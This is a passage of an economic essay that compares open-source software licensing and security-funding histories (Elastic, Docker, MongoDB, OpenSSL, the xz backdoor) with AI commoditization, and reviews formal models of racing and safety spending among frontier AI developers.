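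Elastic spent more on its software despite these losses. Its research and development costs were $56 million in the 2018 financial year, $101 million in 2019 and $452 million in 2026, when they rose by 24 percent, faster than revenue. Investors covered the losses because they expected the company to grow, so competition from Amazon did not directly reduce its development budget. Elastic might have spent even more without a competitor of that size.

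Amazon's spending on development must also have risen. Before 2021 it could take each new version of Elasticsearch from Elastic. After the license change it had to pay engineers to write new versions of OpenSearch, largely alone until it handed the project to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in 2024. If the license change was meant to end Amazon's free use of Elastic's new work, it succeeded, though it also produced a permanent competitor.

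Banon drew much the same conclusion when Elastic added the AGPL as an option in 2024. He said the earlier license change had worked because Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork, so Elastic could be open again. Redis gave nearly the same reason the following year. Other companies were moving in the opposite direction. BigDATAwire (2024) compared Elastic's return with Cockroach Labs' decision to withdraw the free basic edition of its database, although individuals and businesses with less than $10 million in annual revenue could use the full version at no cost.

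### Docker: losing to a free alternative

Docker's loss was of a different kind. The company released its software in 2013 because programs that work on one computer often fail on another. Docker packs a program and the other files it needs into a container, so that the program runs the same way on a laptop and on a rented server. Programmers adopted it quickly.

Docker's basic tool was free, and few people would have paid for it. The company planned to earn money from large businesses that run thousands of containers and need orchestration software, which starts containers, spreads them across servers and replaces any that crash. Docker built its own orchestration tool, Swarm, and included it in a paid product for businesses.

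Google released a free orchestration program, Kubernetes, in June 2014. Google had years of experience running containers in its own data centers. It had good reason to give the program away because Amazon was far ahead in cloud computing, and customers who managed their containers with Kubernetes could move more easily to another provider, such as Google. In 2015 Google handed Kubernetes to a neutral foundation, which reassured other companies that they could depend on it. By 2018 Google, Microsoft and Amazon were all selling managed versions. Docker gave in and added Kubernetes support to its own products, a decision it had announced in October 2017.

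The cloud providers gave away Kubernetes, a better-supported alternative to Docker's orchestration software, and earned their money from the servers it ran on. They did not need to resell Docker's software, and a more restrictive license on it would not have stopped them, since Google had written Kubernetes itself.

Docker sold its enterprise business to Mirantis, a cloud software company, in November 2019. Mirantis took over about 750 corporate customers and roughly 300 of Docker's 400 employees. Of the four companies, Docker is the clearest case of a developer shrinking after free software destroyed the market for its main paid product.

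Container technology kept improving while Docker the company declined, as engineers at Google, Red Hat, Microsoft and many smaller firms continued to work on Kubernetes. In 2017 Docker had also given containerd, the component that runs containers, to the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, so its maintenance no longer depended on Docker's finances. The work continued because several rich companies needed the software for businesses that made money from other products.

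What remained of Docker raised $35 million and focused on individual programmers. It kept Docker Desktop, an application that makes containers easy to use on a personal computer, and Docker Hub, a site where people share them. In August 2021 it announced that larger businesses would have to pay for Docker Desktop, starting at $5 per user per month. The application stayed free for personal use and for companies with fewer than 250 employees and less than $10 million in revenue.

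Many users objected, and several free alternatives existed, but enough companies paid that Docker's annual recurring revenue had passed $50 million by early 2022. In March of that year, investors valued the company at $2.1 billion. The fee of a few dollars a month was small compared with a programmer's salary, and replacing a tool that a whole team used every day would have taken time worth more than the fee. Docker had spent years trying to sell orchestration to corporate technology departments, then found a better business in an application it had been giving away.

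### MongoDB: the developer becomes the cloud service

MongoDB launched a managed version of its database, Atlas, in June 2016, more than two years before it wrote the SSPL. Atlas runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's servers, so those companies still earn money from it. But customers sign up with MongoDB, which sets the price.

MongoDB also started with a legal advantage because it had released its database under the AGPL, which many large companies avoid for fear of having to publish their own code. Redis and Elasticsearch had permissive licenses, and Amazon was selling both as managed services before their developers had large cloud businesses. MongoDB had time to establish Atlas before any of the biggest cloud providers offered a close substitute.

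Amazon introduced DocumentDB in January 2019, three months after MongoDB adopted the SSPL. Stratechery's *AWS, MongoDB, and the Economic Realities of Open Source* describes customers as now able to run MongoDB on Amazon's cloud, "Kind of." DocumentDB accepts many of the same commands as MongoDB but uses different code, so the SSPL does not apply to it. A competitor with enough engineers can imitate how a program behaves even if a license stops it from hosting the program itself.

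MongoDB's revenue still rose from $267 million in the year to January 2019 to about $2 billion in the year to January 2025, when Atlas brought in around 70 percent of sales. Judging by revenue, MongoDB captured far more of the value of its database than Redis did. Its annual spending on research and development rose from about $90 million to almost $600 million over the same period. Like Elastic, it was still reporting a net loss at the end of that period, and it paid for its development partly with investors' money.

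Atlas already supplied about a fifth of MongoDB's revenue in the quarter when the company switched to the SSPL, and was growing several times faster than the rest of the business, so the new license doesn't explain this success well. It may have protected Atlas's later growth by keeping the cloud providers from hosting MongoDB's newer versions.

According to RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024), the question is hard to settle because only publicly traded companies publish the necessary accounts, and very few of those have changed the license of their main product. MongoDB changed its license a year after its shares began trading, so there is little earlier data to compare. Elastic has a longer record, and its growth rate was the same in the year of the change and the year after. Both companies' accounts show more clearly that customers will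 pay the developer to run the software than that the new license brought any gain.

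## Who paid for security in shared software, and what carries over to AI

Elastic and MongoDB spent more on their software every year while cloud providers sold rival versions of it. Their accounts don't show how much of that money went to security, the closest equivalent in ordinary software to an AI developer's safety effort. Like AI safety, security is easy to neglect because customers rarely notice it until it fails. The best-documented security failures happened in programs that much of the internet relied on but almost nobody paid for.

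### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library of code that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers steal passwords and encryption keys from servers running OpenSSL. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that Heartbleed exposed 24 to 55 percent of popular encrypted websites.

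The foundation that raised money for OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations. Steve Marquess, who ran its finances, wrote in an essay reproduced by Zeus News that the rest of its income came from the developers' consulting work, billed at $250 an hour. The foundation had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Customers paid for particular features or for help meeting a US government standard for encryption software, but very few paid to have old code reviewed or made more secure. Only one member of the team had no other job.

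OpenSSL's problems went beyond money. Marquess had about $100,000 of signed contracts that nobody was free to work on, because so few people knew the code well enough. OpenSSL also had little organization through which companies could have given it money, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC How Heartbleed Provoked the Reinvention of OpenSSL*. The Heartbleed flaw was publicly visible for two years while large companies and government agencies used the code, so OpenSSL might have missed it even with more funding.

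Within weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund for neglected open-source projects. It had $5.4 million by the end of May 2014, according to Internet News' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014). The Linux Foundation (2014) listed 17 corporate backers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the average was about $320,000 each. The fund paid two full-time developers to work on OpenSSL for three years and commissioned a security audit of it. Other donations paid for two more developers.

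OpenSSL improved quickly after Heartbleed. Walden found that monthly changes to the code more than tripled from about 46. Developers fixed 91 security flaws between 2014 and 2016, more than in the previous 16 years combined, and only five of those flaws were in code written after Heartbleed. The earlier count was low mostly because few people were looking. From 2017 to 2019 the project reported about seven flaws a year, and they were less severe on average. Walden can't separate the effect of the money from that of the publicity, which also attracted hundreds of new contributors, though most made only one change.

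Nearly all the industry fund's initial money eventually ran out, and Matt Caswell of OpenSSL told SecurityWeek that stable funding was still a challenge. OpenSSL (2023) later reported that support contracts had been its main source of income since 2020 and were paying for eight full-time staff. Customers bought help with old versions, or the right to use OpenSSL's government certification in their own products. By the end of 2025, the OpenSSL Corporation (2026), the project's commercial arm, had 21 staff and was close to breaking even on contracts alone.

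Marquess complained in 2014 that certification work took scarce developers away from improving the program. A few years later, the same kind of work was helping pay for general maintenance, because the project could now hire people to do both. Users still contribute directly. By OpenSSL's count, other companies made about 30 percent of the code changes in 2025, and the project's own staff made half.

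### The xz backdoor

One volunteer had maintained xz Utils, a compression program found in many Linux systems, since 2009. *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (Mensching, 2024) quotes emails from 2022 in which he told users that his resources were too limited and reminded them that xz was an "unpaid hobby project". Several accounts, some of them probably fake, complained about the slow progress and urged him to hand over control, while the only person in the discussion who was helping him was planning an attack.

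Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, reconstructed the attack. The attacker joined the project in October 2021, did ordinary maintenance for more than two years and earned the authority to publish new versions. In early 2024 the attacker hid a backdoor in the program that would have let whoever held the key secretly access many servers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it that March after noticing that logins were using too much computing power. Few systems had installed the affected versions by then.

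The backdoor was a way into OpenSSH, a program administrators use to control remote servers. The industry fund had chosen OpenSSH in 2014 as one of the first three projects it would support, but the program's security still depended on the much smaller xz, which some Linux systems loaded alongside it. Fiona Krakenbürger, co-founder of Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, said in DFRLab's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) that a critical component had one maintainer and too little support. A second paid maintainer would have made the stranger's help less necessary, although an attacker this patient might have deceived two people.

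Cybersecurity Dive reported that after the attack, officials at the American cybersecurity agency CISA argued that companies using open-source software must contribute money or developers' time. People had made much the same argument after Heartbleed. By then, an article in ACM Queue had called IT security "a game you can win only by losing first".

OpenSSL and xz show how little security work gets done when every user assumes that somebody else is paying for it. Neither had profits for commoditization to reduce, so they are weaker evidence about a company whose profits fall from a high level, as an AI developer's might.

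### Elastic gives away its security features

Elastic is a closer match because it sold security and then faced a competitor that gave it away. For years, the free version of Elasticsearch had no passwords or encryption, and customers who wanted them needed a paid subscription. In January 2017, attackers copied and deleted data from thousands of unprotected open-source databases and demanded ransoms. In the Elastic forum thread *Ransom attack on Elasticsearch cluster?*, one user complained that the company "thinks data security is optional". Elastic kept charging for passwords and encryption for two more years.

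Amazon released Open Distro on 11 March 2019 with encryption, user accounts and controls on what each user may see, according to AWS's *Keeping Open Source Open*. Elastic made its own versions of these features free that May but continued to charge for some advanced features, such as single sign-on.

Elastic said in its announcement that it wanted everyone to be able to run a secure system, and it linked the change to a new product for running Elasticsearch on Kubernetes, where several teams often share the same machines. It did not mention Amazon. But when an analyst asked about the decision two weeks later, in Elastic's *ESTC Q4 2019 Earnings Call*, chief executive Shay Banon said that the free features would set Elastic apart from cloud vendors that offered only the open-source version. The features were free to use, but Elastic still owned the code, so Amazon could not simply add them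 to its own service.

The order of events and Banon's answer suggest that Amazon's release at least hastened the decision. Banon also said that basic security had not contributed much to sales and that giving it away should not affect renewals, so Elastic expected to lose little revenue. Amazon was also not the first to offer free protection. Kressin (2019), in *Security for Elasticsearch was always free with Search Guard*, points out that Search Guard, an independent add-on, already had nearly the same features in its free edition. Elastic later sued Search Guard's maker, alleging that it had copied Elastic's code and that some of the copied code had ended up in Amazon's package.

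Competition therefore gave users more protection, while the developer lost a paid product. People who don't use Elasticsearch benefited too, because unprotected databases often hold their personal information. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2024) warned that when companies reserve security improvements for premium versions, some users will save money by running the less secure one. But Elastic had already written the features it gave away, and an extra copy cost it almost nothing, so the episode is evidence about how widely a company shares existing protection and little evidence about whether it will pay to develop more.

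Since the forks, the cloud providers have had to pay for security work themselves. Amazon, SAP and Uber were the leading members of OpenSearch's foundation when it started, and Valkey also relies largely on engineers employed by technology companies. These companies probably fund most of the security work on both projects through their payrolls, though their accounts give no separate figure for it. A fork also keeps any undiscovered flaws in the code it copies. In October 2025 Redis and Valkey both had to fix a severe flaw, about 13 years old, that the security firm Wiz had found in their shared code.

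### How cloud providers sell AI models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models much as they sell databases. A customer chooses a model from a menu, sends requests to it and pays through an existing cloud account. But the underlying arrangements for closed and open-weight models are quite different.

A cloud provider can offer a closed model only if the developer agrees, so the two negotiate how to divide the revenue. In late 2025, press reports based on leaked documents said that OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and that Microsoft paid OpenAI about 20 percent of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft would have kept about 80 percent of the revenue from those sales, before paying for the computers. The companies have rewritten their agreement several times, so the current split may be different.

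Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners at full value, so the partners' share has to appear among its expenses. If Anthropic records that share as a cost of selling rather than a cost of serving customers, its 85 percent gross margin overstates what it keeps from those sales.

With an open-weight model, the license determines whether a cloud provider owes the developer anything. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT license, and Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models came out under the Apache license. Both licenses allow anyone to host the model commercially for free. Other developers have been less generous:

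| License | Condition on commercial hosting |
|---|---|
| MIT (DeepSeek R1), Apache 2.0 (Qwen3, gpt-oss) | No payment or permission needed |
| Modified MIT (Moonshot's Kimi K2) | Large services must display the model's name |
| Llama community license (Meta) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| Mistral Research License (Mistral Large 2) | Any commercial use needs a separate agreement |

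Like the licenses that Redis and Elastic aimed at cloud providers, Meta's condition affects only very large companies. It also produced some income. A court filing made public in March 2025 showed that Meta received a share of revenue from companies hosting its Llama models. These terms apply to particular releases, and a developer can choose a stricter or looser license for its next model.

### Where the comparison breaks down

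Training costs make it much harder to continue somebody else's model than somebody else's program. Valkey's engineers could start from the last open version of Redis and improve it a little at a time. Developers can also adapt the last open version of a model, but keeping up with the frontier eventually requires a new training run, which only a few organizations can afford. A cloud provider that drove an open-weight developer out of business might therefore lose its supply of new models, unless it trained its own.

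Closed weights prevent cloud companies from hosting a developer's model without paying, which was the complaint Redis and Elastic had about their software. They do not prevent competitors from distilling the model, much as MongoDB's license did not stop Amazon from imitating its database. A competitor that copies a model's useful abilities does not need to repeat the safety tests done on the original.

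The Elastic precedent is weaker for AI because safety filters cost more to run than security features such as password checks. A password check costs almost nothing, whereas filters reportedly take up 5 to 16 percent of the computing cost of serving a leading AI model. Anthropic spends about 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving its models, so filters would cost it at most 2.4 cents. A company that hosts open-weight models might spend 80 cents of each dollar on computing and keep 5 cents as profit. Filters that used the same share of its computing would cost it between 4 and 13 cents. It would have a strong incentive to use lighter filters or none, especially against dangers that its customers don't worry about.

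Unlike in the software disputes, the cloud providers are also investors in the AI developers. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Google owns part of the company. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the restructuring of October 2025. A cloud provider that put financial pressure on one of these developers would reduce the value of its own stake and might lose one of its biggest customers for computing power. But its incentive to protect the developer is limited, because it also sells competing models and earns money on the computers whichever model customers choose. Shareholders also have no particular reason to want their money spent on safety instead of growth.

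The largest difference between shared software and AI is who gets hurt. Heartbleed exposed the servers of the same companies that later paid to repair OpenSSL, so they were partly protecting themselves when they contributed to the industry fund. Companies that sell or host an AI model have less of this incentive, because most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders.

Repairs work differently for the same reason. A company running OpenSSL installs a security update because the flaw puts the company itself at risk. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it will never install an update that makes it refuse harmful requests. A developer can withdraw a closed model from its service within hours, but it cannot recall open weights.

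### What carries over to closed and open-weight developers

For protections that customers want, closed developers can expect something like Elastic's experience. If one company includes better defenses against data theft at no extra charge, its rivals will find it hard to keep selling theirs as an upgrade. This competitive pressure would work best for protections that cost little to run. It gives no reason to expect more spending on reducing catastrophic risks, which matter less to buyers.

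OpenSSL's recovery is also somewhat relevant to closed developers. Its customers paid for certification and support, and that income funded work that benefited everyone. An AI developer can likewise fund safety research from ordinary sales, as long as those sales stay profitable and its managers choose to spend the money on it. A price war threatens those profits. In the software cases, though, no company is known to have cut security because a competitor took its profits. The closest example of limited money affecting security is the neglect of projects that had hardly any income.

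Only open-weight developers face the problem of free hosting. Under a permissive license, a company may earn money from a model without having paid for any of its testing, while the developer, which should have tested it, earns little from its use. Each can assume that the other has tested the model, just as users of OpenSSL and xz assumed that someone else had checked the code. Popular models from small teams seem most at risk, whereas Alibaba and Meta can pay for testing with income from their other businesses.

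Cloud providers could jointly pay to test open-weight models, much as they paid for OpenSSL's audit. They funded OpenSSL only after a disaster, but its developers could still send a fix to everyone who wanted it. Testing an open-weight model would be comparably useful only before its release, when the cloud providers have not yet earned anything from it.

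## Economic models of the incentive to race

Commoditization reduces the profit an AI developer earns when level with its rivals, and it can also reduce the profit from leading. In a 2005 study of competition and innovation, Philippe Aghion and four other economists argued that a company's incentive to advance is the profit it would earn when ahead minus the profit it earns when level. Price competition hurts level companies most because their products are so similar, which can give them a stronger reason to pull ahead. Economists call this the "escape competition" effect.

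Suppose the leading developer earns 60 a year, while developers that are tied earn 40 each, so a developer gains 20 by pulling ahead for a year. If a price war cuts the profit of tied developers to 5 each and leaves the leader's profit unchanged, the gain rises to 55. If imitators also catch up after two months instead of twelve, the developer collects only a sixth of that gain, or about 9. Research that costs 15 and puts a developer ahead would therefore be profitable before the price war and more profitable during it, but unprofitable once imitators catch up this quickly.

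On these figures, imitation outweighs the price war only if the lead lasts less than about 4.4 months. Some leads at the AI frontier have been that short. The leader's profit may also fall, because it can't charge much more than customers would pay for the next-best model. If that profit fell to 25, the gain would return to 20 even if the lead lasted a full year.

Competition weakens the incentive to innovate for companies that are far behind, since catching up would only bring them into the price war. In data on British companies, Aghion and colleagues found that patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Their argument that competition encourages innovation therefore applies best to closely matched developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their model leaves out safety, which economists have since added in several ways.

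### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

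When nobody knows how capable any team is, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

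*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, and the risk with five teams falls to 60 percent.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, because weak teams then know they have to take risks to win. The risk is also 67 percent if everyone's capability is public, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions.

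Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than skipping precautions. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* equal to 5, the formulas give a risk of 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams skip precautions in this case, and a weak team rarely beats four others.

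Commoditization would probably reduce enmity, in the model's sense, because losing the race does a team less harm if it can soon copy the winner. But imitation also narrows the differences in capability between teams, which lowers *μ*, so skipping precautions more often determines who wins. If imitation halved both enmity and *μ*, the level of safety would not change. These results depend on the assumption that one victory ends the race. A developer that can win back its customers with its next model has less reason to take risks with the current one.

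### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) models how fast competing developers would advance AI if safety work were held fixed. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

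A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer ends up with a company worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth *Π*. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize.

Delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of running models that are already dangerous. Gan combines these effects in *V*, the value of a month, which is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard. A racing developer accepts the extra month if

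*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Hazard avoided by one more month of delay | 8.3% at racing speed |
| *N* | Number of developers at the frontier | 3 |
| *r* | Monthly discount rate, or the loss from being paid a month later | 0.25% |
| *κ* | How strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 per month |
| *π* | The prize as a share of the industry's final value, *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) | 0.5 |

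Suppose one of three developers waits a month while the others carry on. It is responsible for a third of the danger, so its delay lowers the industry's hazard by a third of *V*, the reduction if all three waited. The developer loses 0.25 percent of its expected value to discounting and another 2.5 percent because it becomes less likely to win the prize. It therefore waits only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75 percent, so *V* must be at least about 8.3 percent. At that value, a month of delay by all three would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent.

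A common rule that slows every developer equally doesn't worsen anyone's odds of winning. The industry as a whole also counts the full reduction in hazard, so a month of delay is worthwhile whenever *V* exceeds 0.25 percent. Racing developers require 33 times as much safety to accept the same delay.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
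|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, early arrival doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research, even though it maximizes the developers' joint profits and ignores harm to anyone else. One developer that slows to the same pace alone achieves much less. Its rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

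The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose *κ* so that racing developers would spend half of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would help if the race were that dangerous, but not how dangerous the real race is. If the initial risk were 25 percent instead, the rule would lower it to 3.8 percent.

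The share of the danger that comes from the contest for the prize is also uncertain. In the main case, removing only the contest closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each developer already takes into account all the danger it causes, removing the contest closes only the remaining 39 percent. With the lower starting risk, these figures are 69 and 20 percent.

Delay is justified only if safety researchers learn from the extra time. Otherwise, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow development.

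### How commoditization changes the calculation

Commoditization could raise or lower *N*, the number of developers. Distillation and open weights help newcomers approach the frontier, while a long price war could force some developers to merge or close. The value of *V* at which developers accept a month of delay is 5 percent with two developers, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Two racing developers take about 28 months and face a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four take less than 15 months and face an 81 percent risk.

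An imitator adds to *N* only if it advances the frontier itself, and many low-cost sellers do not. Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own hazard instead, the reward for speed peaks at three developers, and each developer may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises as developers join in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

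The prize effect works most directly through *κ*, which sets how much a lead improves a developer's chance of winning the prize. In the main calculation, a developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all are level. Imitation and easy switching would lower *κ* by making a head start count for less. Halving *κ* cuts capability research from 50 to 8 percent of computing power, lengthens the takeoff period to 29 months and lowers the risk to 49 percent. But developers who expect AI to start improving itself may believe that even a short lead is decisive, which would raise *κ*. Doubling *κ* raises the risk to 81 percent, however cheap today's models are.

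The effect of lower prices on *π* depends on whether they reduce the prize proportionally more than *B*, the value that each developer keeps whether or not it wins. The prize starts at three times *B*. If commoditization cuts the prize by two-thirds and leaves *B* alone, *π* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the risk falls to 49 percent. If a price war instead cuts *B* by two-thirds and the winner still collects the full prize, *π* rises to 0.75. Developers then race as fast as they can, and the risk reaches 81 percent. If both shrink in the same proportion, neither *π* nor the speed of the race changes.

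This is the escape-competition effect again. Lower profits across the industry slow the race only if the winner's profit falls by more than the other developers' profits.

### Shared discoveries and hidden ones

In one version of Gan's model, the race disappears even without a rule to stop it. Every developer publishes each capability discovery immediately, so they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each of the *N* developers has a one-in-*N* chance of winning the prize, whatever it does.

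Publication also changes how much danger each developer takes into account. Normally, a developer that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only its share of the added danger. When the frontier is shared, its extra research moves every developer, including itself, forward a little and raises the common danger in the same proportion. It therefore weighs benefit against danger as the whole industry would, and slows to the pace of the common rule.

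Today's open-weight models fall far short of this. They are usually released months after the best closed models, and a developer can publish weights while keeping its research methods secret. With the main value of *κ*, a six-month head start still multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Gan adds that publication would help foreign competitors, an effect the model leaves out. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, so the calculation also excludes the danger that someone misuses what developers publish.

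Developers also keep their newest models to themselves for a while before deploying them. In Fudenberg and Koh's economic model (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), two companies can keep to a safe pace because each threatens to race if the other does. But if progress becomes visible only when an AI model is deployed, a company can race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacts. The longer progress stays hidden, the harder it is to sustain restraint, unless the risk is so high that neither company would want to race.

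Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model it makes restraint easier. Armstrong's teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to each other afterward, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies adjust their speed continuously. Developers that release new models every few months are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's companies, which is a reason for openness about unreleased models.

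### Whether danger slows anyone down

Fudenberg and Koh also ask when two profit-seeking companies would hold back without government intervention. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. A disaster cannot happen while the more advanced company stays within what safety researchers can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can end both companies' profits at any time.

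A company's own progress raises its profit at the rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate *β*. In the simplest version of the model, the risk is constant once the companies go beyond the safe level. They can't sustain a safe pace if the risk is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and they won't race forever if it is above (1 − *g*)*α*. Between these two values, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

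With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Commoditization makes rival models closer substitutes, so a rival's progress should hurt a company more. If *β* rises to 1.8, the lower cutoff drops to 0.1 because two companies that advance together gain very little. The upper cutoff stays at 1 because a company whose rival will race regardless can't prevent that damage but still gains from its own progress. If commoditization also reduces *α*, both cutoffs fall.

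This is the most favorable result for the view that commoditization leaves more room for caution, but at many levels of risk, commoditization makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it. The result also assumes that a completely safe pace exists and that both companies know what it is, which nobody does for frontier models.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect how soon competitors deploy, because the same risk appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of the decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the danger does affect the leader's choice, because slowing down makes its own future safer.

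Companies may even race toward something they expect to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, companies keep racing when their number exceeds a critical level, although achieving AGI then has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

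### When less money means more risk

Gan leaves sales revenue out of the developers' payoff. In the main calculation, developers use 45 percent of their computing power to serve customers, but their choices depend only on the value of the company and the prize at the end of the takeoff period. A price war therefore can't reduce any developer's safety budget in this model.

If sales did count, lower prices could either intensify or weaken the race. A developer that earns less from each customer loses less revenue when it moves chips from serving customers to research, so it might race harder. But it would also have less money to buy chips.

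Gan's results suggest what might happen if the budget effect reduced safety research. When safety researchers learn a quarter more slowly, waiting brings less protection, so racing developers raise capability research to its maximum of 95 percent and the risk reaches 89 percent. The paper's learning formula implies that cutting safety research from 5 to 1.25 percent of computing power would slow learning by that much. Extra safety research doesn't slow the race. If every developer gives safety research 25 percent of computing power, capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent. This offsets part of the benefit, but the risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, does not slow the race in Gan's model because it leaves each developer free to choose its speed.

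Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race in which each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely if it wins. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of companies is below the critical number, because companies then have enough to work on both capability and safety, but above that number it makes AGI more dangerous.

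A price war that drains developers' money would therefore delay AGI, but it would make AGI riskier when it came if the industry had a few leading developers, and less risky if the industry was crowded. Commoditization might turn a concentrated industry into a crowded one, but the crowding would itself push companies toward speed. Applying the result to today's developers requires knowing whether they expect AGI to be worth having on average, since that expectation determines the critical number.

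One company's restraint also influences its competitors more in this model than in Gan's. If a company can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's main calculation, a small act of restraint has almost no effect on competitors, and their response depends on the number of developers and the size of the prize.

### Releasing a model before testing is finished

Developers most often have to decide whether to release a finished model now or keep testing it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this choice for two companies over two periods. Each can deploy in the first period, or test its model and deploy in the second. A company that deploys early keeps more than half of the market if its model proves safe and its rival enters later.

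Suppose two companies each have a model with a 52 percent chance of being unsafe. A company that serves the whole market for one period earns 1 if its model is safe and pays 1 in damages if it is not, so deploying immediately loses 0.04 on average. If testing would reveal any problem, the companies would maximize their combined profit by waiting for the results.

Now suppose an early entrant keeps 60 percent of the later market instead of 50. If the two models are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, there is a 48 percent chance that the companies will later share a market. The extra tenth of that market is worth 0.048 on average, more than the expected loss of 0.04. So each company deploys early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

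If the models' risks are unrelated, both models are safe only 23 percent of the time, and the early entrant's advantage is worth just 0.023, too little to justify deploying alone. But if both companies deploy early, they split the market and the expected loss, so each loses only 0.02. A company that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy too, out of what Choi and colleagues describe as a fear of missing out.

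Commoditization affects both parts of this calculation. If customers switch easily, an early entrant might keep only 52 percent of the market, and both companies would wait. But distillation makes models more alike. Similar models are more likely to both be safe and compete later, which makes an early start more valuable.

Similarity between models can also make companies wait too long to release them. When tests are unreliable, a rival's release is a good way to learn whether one's own model is safe, so each company may wait for the other to take the risk. Early release can then be in the companies' joint interest because, by assumption, they can withdraw an unsafe model after one period. They could not withdraw a model released with open weights.

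The main version of the model keeps prices fixed, but an extension lets competition reduce profits. When AI models are moderately risky and the first-mover advantage is fairly strong, lower profits widen the range of conditions that produce a race to the bottom. Lower profits weaken each company's incentive to deploy early, but they weaken the companies' joint interest in early deployment even more. A price war could therefore make early releases rarer while increasing the share that leave the companies themselves worse off than if they had waited.

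## Economic models of the incentive to pay for safety

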